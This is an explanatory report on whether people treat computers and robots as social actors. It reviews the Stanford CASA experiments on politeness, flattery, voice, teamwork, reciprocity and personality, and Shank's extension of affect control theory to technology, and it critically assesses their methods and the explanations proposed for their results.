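# Do people treat computers and robots as social actors? Social responses, shared labels and shared feelings

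## What does it mean to treat a machine as a social actor?

People follow many unwritten rules with one another, such as returning favours and softening criticism when its target is in the room. Since the early 1990s, researchers in communication, psychology and sociology have studied whether people apply such rules to computers, and later to robots, voice assistants and chatbots. Much of this work belongs to the "computers are social actors" (CASA) research programme, which Clifford Nass and his colleagues began at Stanford University. A second line of work draws on affect control theory, a mathematical account from sociology of how people label the participants in an event and what they feel about those labels. In 2010 the sociologist Daniel Shank proposed extending the theory from people to technology. Both lines of work concern technological actors, meaning computers, programs, robots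 or AI systems that someone sees as doing something to or with someone.

The best-known CASA experiment tests whether people are polite to a computer. A person sits at a computer that presents some facts, gives a test on them and then displays a message that it has done a great job as a tutor. The same computer then displays a questionnaire about how competent, friendly and helpful the tutor was. Another person goes through the identical session but fills in the questionnaire on a second computer across the room. Suppose that people who answer on the tutoring computer give the tutor kinder ratings, on average, than people who answer on the second computer.

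Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, their book on this research for general readers, explain the comparison with the example of Ed Koch, a mayor of New York who liked to ask people how he was doing. Most people would tell him he was doing fine. If a newspaper pollster rang that evening with the same question, they might be franker, because the mayor's feelings would no longer be at stake. A computer has no feelings to hurt, so a person who regards it purely as a tool has no reason to answer differently depending on which screen shows the question. A kinder rating on the first screen would be a social response, meaning behaviour or judgement that follows a rule people normally apply to other people. The evidence is the difference between the two groups, since one person who gives a warm rating may just have found the tutor good.

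People also react to objects that carry social meaning without treating them as actors. In a review of *The Media Equation*, Dourish gave the example of someone who throws away a newspaper in anger at an article. The anger is real, but the reader isn't treating the newspaper as a social actor. Someone who rates a computer kindly might likewise be responding to its programmer, a possibility that Sundar and Nass (2000) later tested in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, accordingly limit CASA to machines that people can take for the source of a message. This excludes a telephone carrying a friend's voice, which is only a channel for the message.

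### The media equation and the CASA method

Reeves and Nass's media equation, "media equal real life", is the claim that people respond to media as they respond to real people and places. It is broader than CASA because it also covers television and still pictures, and includes what Reeves and Nass call natural rules as well as social ones. For instance, people attend to things that move towards them, so a picture of an approaching object should also grab their attention. CASA is the research programme that tests the equation on computers, with the computer in the role of a partner.

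Researchers take an established finding about how people treat each other, replace one of the people with a computer, and test whether the finding still holds. For example, people like to be praised by others even when they have not earned the praise, so researchers predict that people will like a computer that flatters them. To test this, they repeat the original experiment with a computer tutor praising students in place of a human one, and analyse the data by the standards of the first study.

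Researchers who repeat a social science study with a machine in place of a person can draw on a century of hypotheses and measures, including many hypotheses that an engineer would never think to test. But the new study also inherits any flaws in the original. Dourish complained that the borrowed rules were too broad and ignored the context in which people act, and that a laboratory is itself a peculiar social situation. A failed replication is also hard to interpret, because the rule may not extend to machines or the substitution may have lost something that mattered.

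Even a successful experiment can show less than it seems to, because the basic design has no human partner. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) told some students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer they worked with, and told others that they would be judged only on their own work. The first group felt more like part of a team and moved their answers closer to the computer's suggestions. The researchers concluded that being in a team with a computer has the same effects as being in a team with another human. But every student worked with a computer, and the human side of the comparison came from earlier publications about other people doing other tasks.

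### A weak and a strong reading

That missing comparison matters because writers use CASA to mean two things. The weak claim is that people apply some social rules to machines, and the strong claim is that people respond to machines just as they do to people.

Nass started near the weak reading. In his seminar talk *Computers Are Social Actors*, Nass (1992) reported that experimenters could induce people to use "a number of social rules" when they evaluate computers. Four years later he and Reeves wrote that "All people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media." Their publisher, CSLI Publications, went further on its page for *The Media Equation*, describing people's interactions with new technologies as "identical to real social relationships". Both readings still appear in later work. In *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, Lombard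 and Xu (2021) credit Nass with showing that people treat computers in "some of the ways we treat humans". They then give the field's general tenet as users responding to technologies "as if they were real people", which they think needs refining.

The strong reading also combines two separate claims. The first is that everyone responds socially to machines, including experts, whatever their experience. The second is that these responses are as strong as responses to a person. Everyone could be slightly polite to computers and far more polite to people, which would make the first claim true and the second false. Or a few people might treat a chatbot exactly as they treat a friend while the rest treat it as software.

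These claims need different evidence. For the weak reading, a difference between two groups who both work with machines is enough, as with the two groups of raters above. To show that people respond equally to machines and humans, an experimenter has to test a human partner as well as the machine and compare the sizes of the two effects. To show that the response is universal, researchers need participants from more than one country and more than one decade. Nass himself listed "U.S. only" among the deficiencies of the media equation in his lecture slides, *Social Aspects of Human-Technology Interaction*. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, reran the politeness experiment and found no difference between the groups, which counts against universality in particular.

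Reeves and Nass accepted that people can remind themselves that a film is only a film, or think of a computer as a tool. But they argued that doing so takes effort, that tired or busy people tend not to bother, and that nobody keeps it up for long. Finding that most people treat a computer as a computer without trying would refute their claim, but finding someone who does so on reflection would not.

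### Politeness without belief

A social response is a behavior, such as being polite to a computer, and people can show it without believing that the computer has feelings. Researchers call the belief that a non-human thing has human traits, such as feelings or intentions, anthropomorphism. A programmer may give a computer tutor a kind rating on the tutor's own screen and still reject the idea that it minds what rating it gets. Anthropomorphism can also occur without a social response. For example, a child may be sure that a toy robot feels pain and kick it anyway.

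Nass changed how he used the word "anthropomorphism". In the 1992 talk, he said his results showed that computer-sophisticated people exhibit anthropomorphism. By 1996, he and Reeves defined it as a mistaken belief that inanimate objects are human, called it rare, and denied that it was the basis of the media equation. Their participants used computers every day, and many wrote their own programs. When the researchers explained their prediction after the experiment, every participant said that they had not changed their ratings to be polite to a computer and never would.

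Reeves and Nass use such statements somewhat awkwardly. They discount what participants say about their own politeness, on the ground that social responses are unconscious, yet rely on what participants say to rule out make-believe and thoughts of the programmer. To rule out belief in the computer's feelings, they mostly rely on having picked people who were unlikely to hold it. That is a reasonable precaution, but it means that the absence of anthropomorphism is inferred from the kind of people who took part, and so is less well supported than the politeness, which was measured as a difference between groups.

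Other researchers use the word "anthropomorphism" more loosely. Lombard and Xu write of both "mindless" and "mindful" anthropomorphism, and by their definition the polite programmer may well be anthropomorphising without noticing. The narrower sense, conscious belief, is more useful for separating what people do from what they think, and Heyselaar makes the same distinction.

### Labels, sentiments and impressions

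A CASA experiment tests one rule at a time, so it offers no general way to predict how people will judge a machine that does something unexpected, such as a chatbot that scolds a customer. David Heise built affect control theory to make such predictions about people. He began developing it in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *The Theory*, an overview on the theory's website.

When a nurse mocks a patient, an observer first names what is going on. "Nurse" and "patient" are identity labels, names for kinds of actor that members of a culture recognise. Each label carries a sentiment, the stable feeling that members of the culture attach to it, and in most places people think well of nurses. The event then leaves an impression, a temporary feeling about this nurse, which here is much worse than the sentiment. Affect control theorists call the distance between impressions and sentiments deflection,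 and their central idea is that people act and interpret events so as to keep it small. The observer may expect the nurse to apologise, or may decide that the remark was a friendly joke. If neither works, the observer may replace the label "nurse" with "bully", which fits what happened.

To make this precise, Heise used the semantic differential, a technique for measuring feelings about words that Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum presented in *The Measurement of Meaning* (1957). People place a word on a series of scales between opposite adjectives, such as good and bad or strong and weak. Answers on many of these scales rise and fall together, so Osgood could reduce them to three dimensions: evaluation (bad to good), potency (weak to strong) and activity (quiet to lively). Affect control researchers commonly record scores on these dimensions, called EPA ratings, from -4 to +4. Impressions and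 sentiments are on the same scales, so a researcher can subtract one from the other.

Rating labels on three scales distinguishes some that a single scale of liking would not. People may think equally well of babies and judges, but babies seem weak and lively while judges seem powerful and sedate, and people expect very different things of them. The encyclopedia article *Affect Control Theory and Impression Formation* reports that Osgood and later colleagues used the method with speakers of diverse languages in more than twenty-five nations. Two cultures can share the three dimensions but rate "robot" quite differently on them.

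### Shank's three questions

Heise's theory was about people. Shank (2010) argued in *An Affect Control Theory of Technology* that the answer to three questions must be "yes" before anyone applies the theory to technological actors.

*Do people view interactions with machines as social behaviour?* Affect control theory covers events in which someone directs a social act at someone, and much use of technology may not fit that description. A person typing figures into a spreadsheet is plausibly just using a tool. Shank answered yes because he took the CASA literature to suggest that any minimal cue of social behaviour from a technology is enough to bring out a social response. But his question is about how people see the interaction, and the Stanford participants behaved politely and denied it. Someone who would describe the session as "using a program" seems not to have labelled it as social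 at all. The CASA results support his answer only if people can label events as unreflectively as they seem to have been polite, and the politeness experiment did not test that.

*Do people give machines shared identity labels?* Shank argued that they do, but offered no data. People call human beings doctors, racists or bartenders, and they call technologies computers, computer viruses or biological weapons. He thought technologies had clearer identities than human beings. Makers work to establish a name and often print it on the object, as Apple did with the iPod, while one human being may have hundreds of identities, some of which rarely come up. The argument works well for a music player but is less convincing for a conversational program, which one person may call a chatbot and another an assistant, because the prediction changes with the label.

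*Do people in the same culture share sentiments about those labels?* If they do not, the theory cannot apply, because there is no common feeling for an event to disturb. If they do, but the sentiments form a different pattern from those about human identities, the theory might apply in modified form. Shank found little existing data, so he had students at the University of Georgia rate technology terms on the three EPA scales. He said three results would count against shared sentiments: much wider disagreement than in earlier surveys, ratings of related terms that made no intuitive sense, or a split between heavy and light users.

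Shank wrote that partial evidence might call for additional scope conditions, or limits on where the theory applies. Even a yes to all three questions would not show that the theory's predictions about machines are right. He left two other questions to experiments: whether impressions of machines change after an event the way impressions of people do, and whether observers try to keep a stable view of a situation when one of the actors is a machine.

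This report takes the three questions in order. For the first, it covers the CASA experiments, the explanations for their results, and their replications. For the second, it covers studies of what changes when a partner is called a "computer", "robot" or "AI", and for the third, surveys of how people feel about such names. After that, it covers tests of whether those feelings predict how people judge what a machine does.

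## What did the first experiments at Stanford find?

Reeves, Nass and their colleagues tested the media equation in thirty-five studies, according to *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004), a master's thesis in computer science.

Many of the computer experiments used either the tutoring task from the politeness experiment or the Desert Survival Problem, which psychologists had already used to study people working together. In the Desert Survival Problem, a student imagines being stranded in a desert and ranks twelve objects by their value for survival. The student then exchanges views on each object with the computer and ranks them again. The researchers kept the task the same for everyone and varied a social detail, such as which computer asked for an opinion or whether its voice was male.

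### Politeness

Nass and colleagues published the full account of the politeness experiment in *Are people polite to computers?* (1999). Thirty Stanford undergraduates took part, ten in each of three groups. Heyselaar, who later worked from the original scripts, describes the procedure.

The session began with tutoring. The computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, for example that 43 per cent of American teenagers kiss on the first date. After each fact, the student marked on a three-point scale how much they already knew about it. The experimenter had said that the computer would choose the facts from a stock of 1,000 based on these answers, but every student saw the same 20 in the same order. The researchers told this story so that students would feel they were interacting with the computer and not just reading from it.

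Students then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions, which the computer supposedly drew at random from 5,000. One asked what percentage of Americans marry their high school prom date. Students wrongly believed that each question had a correct answer, so the researchers could give everyone the same score, 8 out of 12. As the computer went through the questions, it also praised its own teaching, saying roughly that it had supplied very useful facts and had therefore done extremely well. This made it clear that a favorable evaluation would be the polite answer.

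Students then judged how well 21 adjectives described the session, twelve about the tutoring (such as "helpful" and "warm") and nine about the scoring (such as "accurate" and "fair"). Ten students answered on the computer they had been using, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten with paper and pencil. The researchers combined the ratings into a single index, on which the same-computer group averaged 5.6 out of 10 and the other-computer group 4.5. The paper group also gave lower ratings than the same-computer group. The choice of computer accounted for just over a third of the variation in the two computer groups' ratings (omega-squared = 0.36).

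The researchers also predicted that polite answers would vary less than honest ones, because people's honest opinions differ but politeness leads them to the same kind remark. The standard deviation within a group, averaged across the adjectives, was 2.0 for people who answered on the same computer and 2.5 for those who answered on the other one. Ratings near the top of a scale also vary less, but an average of 5.6 out of 10 is well below the top, so the narrower spread is some independent support for politeness. A further study with another 30 participants gave the same results with computers that used a voice.

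The result is striking mainly because the text version had so few human cues. It had no voice and no pictures of people or characters. The computer called itself "this computer" rather than "I", never used the student's name, and avoided any wording that suggested a self or emotions. The students still gave it kinder ratings, and later denied having softened them out of politeness. But the computer did use language, act as a teacher, seem to adapt to the student and praise its own work, so a spreadsheet that asked for feedback might have got franker answers.

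The results could also reflect caution towards the experimenters rather than concern for the computer's feelings. The first machine had just recorded the students' answers and test scores, so those who gave their ratings on it might have been more guarded, sensing that the experimenters would read the ratings next to the scores. Students who walked to another room or picked up a pencil might have felt more anonymous. This caution would make ratings on the first machine kinder and more uniform.

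The groups were also very small, with ten people in each. The difference of 1.1 points had a t statistic of 3.5, which implies a standard error of about 0.3, so the data are compatible with a true difference of about 0.4 to 1.8 points. With groups this small, a difference has to reach nearly a full standard deviation to be statistically significant, so small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overstate it. Heyselaar calculated that a researcher would need 64 people per group for a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and found no effect with 132 participants.

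### Praise from a second computer

People tend to distrust self-praise and to think better of someone who praises others. Nass and his colleagues tested this rule with computers before they published the politeness result, and Nass listed it among his findings in the 1992 talk. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993), Nass, Steuer and colleagues reported that people judged praise more valid and friendlier when one computer praised another than when a computer praised itself.

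The experiments used the tutoring task. According to Chiasson's summary, the evaluation at the end either praised or criticised both the student's performance and the computer's own. In a further study, a second computer evaluated the tutor. Students liked the tutoring computer significantly more when the second computer praised it, and thought it less intelligent and less likeable when the second computer criticised it.

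The abstract of the 1992 talk gives the rule for criticism as "derogation of others is friendlier than is derogation of self". Chiasson states the opposite rule for humans, that people warm to those who criticise themselves and dislike those who criticise others. The abstract's wording is probably a slip, since Chiasson also reports that people reacted to the computers' criticism as they do to human criticism.

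These studies help answer the objection that people are responding to the programmer. If a student was thinking of the programmer, praise from the second computer would be as self-serving as praise from the first, since the same person could have written both messages. According to Chiasson, participants said afterwards that they had assumed one programmer was behind both machines, yet they had treated the machines as separate. Sundar and Nass tested the objection more directly. They gave everyone the same interaction, but told some participants they were dealing with computers and others that they were dealing with the software's programmers. The two groups responded differently, which would be odd if everyone had been thinking of the programmer.

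### Flattery

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested the rule about unearned praise by having 41 people work with a computer on a task. By Chiasson's account, the task was a guessing game in which participants suggested questions that would improve the system. One group received praise they believed was sincere. Another received equally warm comments but knew that these had no connection with the quality of their suggestions, and a third received neutral feedback.

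The flattered participants felt better than those with neutral feedback, thought they had performed better, and rated both the interaction and the computer higher. Their responses were similar to those of people who believed the praise. According to Chiasson's summary, participants dismissed criticism when they knew it was random, but felt worse about themselves and the computer when they thought it was deserved. So people enjoyed meaningless praise but discounted meaningless criticism, as the psychology of human praise would predict.

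Fogg and Nass concluded that flattery from a computer can have the same general effects as flattery from a person. But a cheerful message may improve someone's mood whatever its source, and people in a good mood tend to rate everything more highly. The experiment had no condition in which the same words came from something nobody would call a social actor, such as a fortune cookie. The flattery result is therefore weaker evidence that people treat computers socially than the politeness result, in which both computer groups had read the same praise and differed only in the place where they answered the questionnaire.

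### Voices and gender

In the text version of the politeness experiment, students behaved as though each computer were a separate party. Once computers had voices, the voice mattered more than the machine. In one study Chiasson summarises, students heard a tutorial in a male voice and then answered questions about it on the same computer. They rated the tutorial more highly when the same voice asked the questions than when a new voice did. In another study, a voice on a second computer evaluated the tutorial. Changing computers made no difference. Students responded to a familiar voice as the same actor and to an unfamiliar voice as a new one.

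A related study had mixed results. When a second male voice praised the tutorial, students rated it higher than when the original voice praised itself, as the rule about self-praise predicts. With female voices, praise from a second voice lowered the rating. Reeves and Nass counted both outcomes as evidence that people treat two voices as two actors. That is fair, because any difference between one voice and two supports this narrow claim. But the result for female voices contradicted the prediction about praise, and the study is a weak test of a theory that could accommodate either result.

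In 1997 Nass, Moon and Green reported an experiment with 40 participants on whether a computer's voice alone would bring out gender stereotypes. They tested three stereotypes: that a man's evaluation carries more weight than a woman's, that people like evaluation less when it comes from a woman, and that women know more about relationships while men know more about technical subjects. One computer, the tutor, taught each participant about love and relationships, mass media and computers in a male or female voice. The participant answered questions on a second computer, and a third, also with a male or female voice, evaluated the participant and the tutor.

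All three stereotypes appeared. Students gave more weight to praise in a male voice and thought better of the tutor after hearing it. They found the male-voiced evaluator friendlier. They rated the female-voiced tutor as better at teaching love and relationships and worse at teaching computing. The computers had no faces or names to suggest a gender, and the teaching material did not change with the voice.

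It is less clear who the students were stereotyping. A listener who hears a woman explain computing may think less of that woman without having any view about the machine. The same doubt applies more strongly to a companion study, in which the researchers altered recordings of six women to make their voices sound lower and louder or higher and softer. Viewers credited the women with more drive, willpower and reasoning skill when their voices sounded more masculine. The study shows that a small change in voice can set off a stereotype, but the viewers were judging real people on video, so it doesn't show whether people treat computers as social actors.

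### Teams and favours

In the teammate experiment by Nass and colleagues, students who expected to share the computer's evaluation felt more like part of a team. The researchers also tested whether a team name would be enough, because psychologists had found that people favour members of their own group even when only a badge and a sign on a door define it. They told half of their 56 undergraduates that they belonged to the "blue team" and would work with the "blue computer". They told the others that they were a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Half of the students under each label expected to share the computer's evaluation and half expected to be evaluated separately, which made four groups of 14.

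All the students worked on the Desert Survival Problem. The computer generated its ranking from the student's own by a fixed rule, so an item the student placed second always appeared fifth on the computer's list. Every student therefore faced the same amount of disagreement, and the computer gave everyone the same arguments. Sharing an evaluation raised the scores on all seven measures. The team name had no effect on any of them, with differences smaller than chance alone would typically produce.

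The researchers suggested that a name may work among people only when it makes them feel that they depend on one another. Whatever the reason, this social rule did not carry over to computers, which was an exception in a programme that mostly published successes. The result also weakens the claim that any minimal cue is enough to prompt a social response.

A sceptic could explain the effect of the shared evaluation without supposing that students felt part of a team. Someone whose result is tied to a machine has a practical reason to take its output seriously, as a pilot does with an altimeter. The researchers noted that computer users nearly always depend on the machine's performance. It is harder to explain in this way why students also found the computer's information friendlier, but that was the weakest of the seven effects. Some of the other effects also measured nearly the same thing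 as each other. For example, two of the three questions in the cooperation score also counted towards the score for openness to influence.

A label did make a difference in a study of television sets that Chiasson describes. The experimenters told half of the viewers that they were watching an ordinary set. The other half watched two sets, one with a sign calling it a news television and the other an entertainment television. Everyone saw the same programmes, but those who watched the specialist sets thought the news more informative and of higher quality, and the entertainment funnier. A sign about what a set is for gives viewers an expectation that affects how they judge the programmes, whereas calling a computer "blue" gives a student no expectation about it.

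One of the more persuasive experiments measured how much work people would do for a computer, since giving a rating can take little effort. Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested the rule that people should help those who have helped them. The 76 participants first did a task in which a computer appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half got very useful information and the rest got mediocre information. They could then help a computer build a palette that matched human colour perception, by comparing colours on the screen for as long as they liked. Half did this on the computer that had run the search and half on an identical one.

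Participants completed an average of 11.0 comparisons for a computer that had given them useful information and 5.9 for a different computer. They also spent longer working for the computer that had helped them (104 seconds against 60) and reported being happier. The researchers concluded that participants did better work for that computer too, because they got more answers right (4.47 against 3.19). This is less convincing, because participants who did nearly twice as many comparisons had more chances to be right, unless the researchers scored everyone on the same number.

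People who had received mediocre information made more mistakes when they then worked on the same computer than when they switched to a different one, which Fogg and Nass called retaliation. If people had just disliked changing machines, this group should also have worked better for the computer they knew. A generous mood doesn't explain the result either, because people who had received useful information would then have been generous to the second computer as well.

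People may still have done more for a computer that had proved useful without feeling any debt to it, because they thought improving a good system was a better use of their time. The researchers had presented the colour task as a way to help the computer. Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, later found no link between a computer's helpfulness and the number of favours that 54 students did for it.

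Reciprocity also covers personal information, since a person who hears a confidence often offers one in return. Shechtman and Horowitz (2003), in *Media Inequality in Conversation*, list self-disclosure among the topics on which the Stanford researchers reported success with computers. This stretches the idea of a favour a good deal, because a computer can supply useful search results but has no private life to confide.

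### Personality and ethnic group

Several experiments tested whether people would like a computer with a personality similar to their own. In *How Real Are Computer Personalities*, Moon and Nass (1996) used a psychological test of whether a computer's personality is real. For research purposes, it is real if people respond to it as they tend to respond to a human one, regardless of the machine's inner workings.

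In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) gave 48 people a standard personality test, classed them as dominant or submissive, and paired each at random with a dominant or submissive computer for a problem-solving task. The dominant computer made assertions and gave commands, expressed high confidence and always went first. The submissive one made suggestions and asked questions, expressed low confidence and always went second. Both gave the same information.

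Participants rated one computer as more dominant and the other as more submissive. They rated neither as warmer or more competent overall, but dominant participants rated the dominant computer higher on both, and submissive participants rated the submissive one higher. Participants whose computer matched their own personality were also more satisfied with the interaction and with their own performance.

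This pattern rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that people generally prefer one style of writing, because both kinds of participant would then have preferred the same computer. But the pattern could still reflect taste. A blunt person may prefer a blunt instruction manual, and a cautious person one full of qualifications, without forming a relationship with either. The experiment shows that users respond to a style as psychologists would predict from human personality, but not that they respond to it as someone's style.

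Moon and Nass (1996), in *Adaptive Agents and Personality Change*, drew on a finding that people are more attracted to someone who becomes agreeable than to someone who has been agreeable throughout. They had 88 participants, half dominant and half submissive, work with a computer for two rounds. The computer's style stayed the same for some participants and switched between rounds for others. Participants rated a computer that started out unlike them and became similar as more useful than one that was similar all along (7.20 against 5.98). It also scored higher on social attraction, intellectual attraction and emotional satisfaction.

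This result is hard to explain by taste alone, because someone who just likes blunt text should prefer two rounds of it to one. It fits better with people taking the change as a kind of compliment, or at least as an accommodation. Yet a computer that moved away from the participant's style scored 5.91 on social attraction, slightly below the one that moved closer (6.06) and above the one that stayed similar throughout (5.12). Participants seem to have liked a computer that changed, even when it became less like them. Novelty could account for some of this, because a program that behaves differently in the second round is less dull.

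People also respond to a computer's apparent ethnicity. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which participants identified with computer agents of their own ethnic group. In one, people found a computer more trustworthy when the face on its screen shared their ethnicity. A face is a far stronger cue than the plain text of the politeness study, and participants may have trusted the face rather than the computer behind it. Still, people have a lifetime's experience of ethnic groups, whereas the students on the blue team had known about their team for only a few minutes. The categories that transferred to computers were ones that already mattered to people. Nass and Moon explained this by mindlessness, the automatic use of familiar social scripts.

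### Small samples and missing comparisons

Other results besides politeness also rested on small groups. The flattery study had about 14 people in each condition, the personality study had 12 in each pairing of person and computer, and the reciprocity study had 19 in each group. Many of the participants were undergraduates, often at Stanford, which is a narrow sample for a claim about people in general.

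The studies were small, and their number does not quite make up for that. One laboratory ran them, with a few tasks and similar participants, so a flaw in the tutoring task or an unspoken expectation during the sessions could have affected many results at once. Independent teams using other tasks would have provided a better check. Still, the studies covered an impressive variety of social rules, and dismissing all the results would require a different explanation for nearly every experiment. For example, participants' caution towards the experimenters might explain why they rated a tutor more kindly, but not why submissive people preferred a submissive computer.

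Like the teammate experiment, the personality experiment had no human partners. All 48 participants worked with a computer, yet the paper said that social rules "apply equally to human-computer interaction". Earlier studies of interaction between people can show the direction of an effect, such as whether people prefer a similar partner, but they are a poor guide to its size.

In the reciprocity experiment, for instance, a computer's help roughly doubled the work that people did for it. An equally helpful person might also have got 11 comparisons, or might have got 30. If it were 30, people would still be reciprocating to computers, as the weak reading requires, but much less than they do to other people.

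## Why would people follow social rules with something they know is a machine?

The Stanford participants knew they were working with a computer, and those in the politeness study insisted they would never soften a rating to please one. Some researchers attribute this mismatch between knowledge and behaviour to habit or evolution. Others think that people do, in some sense, take the machine for a person, or that they are actually being polite to a human, such as the programmer or the experimenter. These explanations lead to different predictions about who will respond socially, and when.

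### Mindlessness

A diner who answers a waiter's "Enjoy your meal" with "You too" knows that the waiter is not about to eat. The friendly phrase triggers a reply the diner has given hundreds of times, and the diner does not check whether it fits. The psychologist Ellen Langer studied such lapses as mindlessness. *Deep mind in social responses to technologies* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2022) summarises her idea as a state in which people think automatically, miss what is new in a situation and rely on past judgements.

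Nass and Moon used Langer's idea to explain the Stanford results. In their account, a social cue from a computer, such as a question or a word of praise, activates a social script. The script is a remembered sequence of behaviour for a familiar kind of situation, and the person follows it. Gambino and colleagues quote Nass and Moon as writing that people who do this are "essentially ignoring the cues that reveal the essential asocial nature of the computer".

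In one of Nass and Moon's examples, viewers thought more highly of a television set with a specialist's sign on it. Nass and Moon called this a premature cognitive commitment, meaning that the viewers accepted the label at once and did not reconsider it. The example illustrates mindlessness well, but it is a poor example of treating a machine as a person, since people also expect better bread from a shop that sells only bread.

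Mindlessness accounts for the participants' denials, because people can follow a social script without believing that the computer has feelings. It also predicts that people will respond more socially when they are distracted or uninterested, and less when they have a reason to think. In an experiment with 100 people, Ki Joon Kim found that internet-connected devices that seemed to contain several agents gave people a stronger feeling of dealing with a social partner. The effect was larger among people for whom the information had little personal relevance, which fits the prediction, since they presumably had less reason to examine it closely.

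A 2010 test by Lee, described by Xu and colleagues, was less favourable to the mindlessness explanation. Lee reasoned that if mindlessness explains why people fall for a computer's flattery, people with less attention to spare should fall for it more easily. People less inclined to analytical thinking did respond more strongly to the flattery, but people under a heavier mental load became more suspicious of the computer's comments. Lee considered the results equivocal, partly because a person who dislikes analysis is not necessarily mindless.

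Mindlessness is hard to measure because asking people about their reactions makes them think. In 2012, Kim and Sundar tried to get round this by asking some questions directly and others indirectly. Participants denied that a website was humanlike but agreed that words such as "likable" and "sociable" described it. Kim and Sundar took this agreement as a sign of mindless anthropomorphism. But Xu and colleagues point out that participants may have thought carefully before choosing those words. People can also use such words without treating something as a person, as when they call a kitchen friendly.

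Xu and colleagues asked 834 people to compare pairs of technologies from a set of 14, ranging from hardcover books to social robots. Participants judged how different the technologies were in trustworthiness and in how much they made users feel they were communicating with them. One group completed a checklist of each technology's social cues before making the comparisons, and the other group saw it only afterwards. The researchers then mapped each group's judgments, placing similar technologies close together. The two maps were almost the same, with correlations of 0.94 for the feeling of communication and 0.90 for trust. The researchers concluded that the group without the checklist had taken the cues into account mindlessly.

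That conclusion does not follow, because the maps would also match if both groups had judged carefully, or if the checklist had made no difference to anyone. The result shows that people can tell a book from a robot without help, but not that they do so without thinking.

Nass and Moon conceded that their approach "fails to pinpoint precisely when and why mindless behavior will occur". This makes mindlessness hard to refute as an explanation. Loyalty to one's own team is a very familiar script, yet students on the blue team did not favour the blue computer. A supporter of the explanation can say that the cue was too weak, but could not have known that before seeing the result.

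### Old brains

Reeves and Nass offered a deeper cause. They argued that for nearly all of the 200,000 years humans have existed, anything that acted socially was a person, and anything that seemed to approach really was approaching. A brain that formed under those conditions, in their view, accepts what seems real as real. They illustrated this with a story about a US congressional hearing on television violence, where the entertainer Shari Lewis gave a statement through her hand puppet, Lamb Chop. A senator then asked Lewis whether she agreed with Lamb Chop.

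Reeves and Nass summed up the rule people follow in unclear cases as "When in doubt, treat it as human." Their reasoning resembles a broader argument about why people see agents everywhere, which Gray, Yam and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate with a cougar. Mistaking a cougar for a rock can be fatal, while the opposite mistake does little harm, so a tendency to see too many agents may have helped people survive. Some anthropologists go further and propose that the mind has a dedicated device for detecting agents. Gray and colleagues doubt this, but they accept that people are oversensitive to agents.

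The evolutionary argument explains why people flinch at an approaching picture better than it explains why they rate a computer kindly. Children take years to learn manners, which Reeves and Nass themselves call a centrepiece of childhood socialisation. The computer in their study also communicated by text, which people must learn to read. Evolution might have made people ready to treat something as an actor, but they learn how to behave towards it and can presumably revise what they have learned. Dogs are also an exception to the premise that everything social was once a person. People talk to dogs and praise them but don't expect them to keep promises, so they have evidently learned separate manners for a social partner that is not human.

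If people respond socially to computers because their brains evolved before computers existed, experience with computers should not change those responses. Reeves and Nass reported the responses in every group they tested, including children, students, business people and technology experts. This shows that experience does not eliminate the responses, but testing whether it weakens them would require giving novices and experts the same task and comparing the sizes of the effects.

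The book is also inconsistent about whether people can stop the response by thinking about it. It says that "thinking will not make it go away" and, two pages later, that people are "quite capable of thinking their way around it". If social responses to machines are mindless, they should be like the slip of the diner who says "You too", recognises the mistake at once and is embarrassed. If the old-brain argument is right, they should be more like an optical illusion, where someone can measure two lines, find them equal and still see one as longer. Reeves and Nass's view that overriding the response takes constant effort lies somewhere in between. The politeness experiment could not settle the matter, because the researchers told participants about the prediction only after it was over.

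### Anthropomorphism

Nass and Moon rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation. They defined it as a "thoughtful, sincere belief that the object has human characteristics", and their participants said computers did not deserve social treatment. If people do not hold this belief, it cannot cause their politeness.

The argument succeeds on that definition if the participants described their beliefs accurately, but the definition is so demanding that the argument rules out very little. Xu and colleagues cite other psychologists who regard anthropomorphism as partly automatic. On their view, a student might briefly take the computer's message as kindly meant, respond accordingly, and later sincerely deny that computers mean anything. This would produce the same ratings as mindlessly following a social script. Lee tried to separate these two explanations in a flattery experiment. If flattery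 works because the computer seems human, it should work better from a more humanlike character on the screen than from plain text, but it did not. That is evidence against both kinds of anthropomorphism, although a more convincing character might have had an effect.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, asked when people anthropomorphise and when they do not, and traced anthropomorphism to three psychological factors.

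People know humans better than any other kind of agent, so this knowledge comes readily to mind when they meet an unfamiliar agent. It should have less influence on someone who knows how the machine works.

People want to understand, predict and control what happens around them. Supposing that a printer is in a bad mood at least gives them a way to make sense of its behaviour.

*The need for company.* People who lack human contact may look for it elsewhere.

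*Are you looking at me*, an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, describes evidence that the need for company can lead people to see human traits in things that aren't human. People who scored higher on a loneliness questionnaire were more likely to give such traits to Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels that runs away so that its owner has to get up and catch it. That is only a correlation, but in follow-up experiments the researchers used films and other cues to make people feel lonely. These people became more likely to describe animals as sympathetic and considerate, and to believe in ghosts, angels or a god. The experiments show that loneliness can be a cause, though they concerned animals and spirits, not gadgets. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (Borges and Gill, 2026) connects the same need to AI, citing a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues that identified difficulty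 relating to other people as one driver of intimate relationships with AI.

Epley and colleagues' theory has an advantage over the mindlessness and old-brain explanations because it predicts differences between people and between situations. But it explains what people attribute to things, while CASA is about how people behave. A full explanation of the Stanford results would therefore need evidence that people who anthropomorphise more also follow more social rules.

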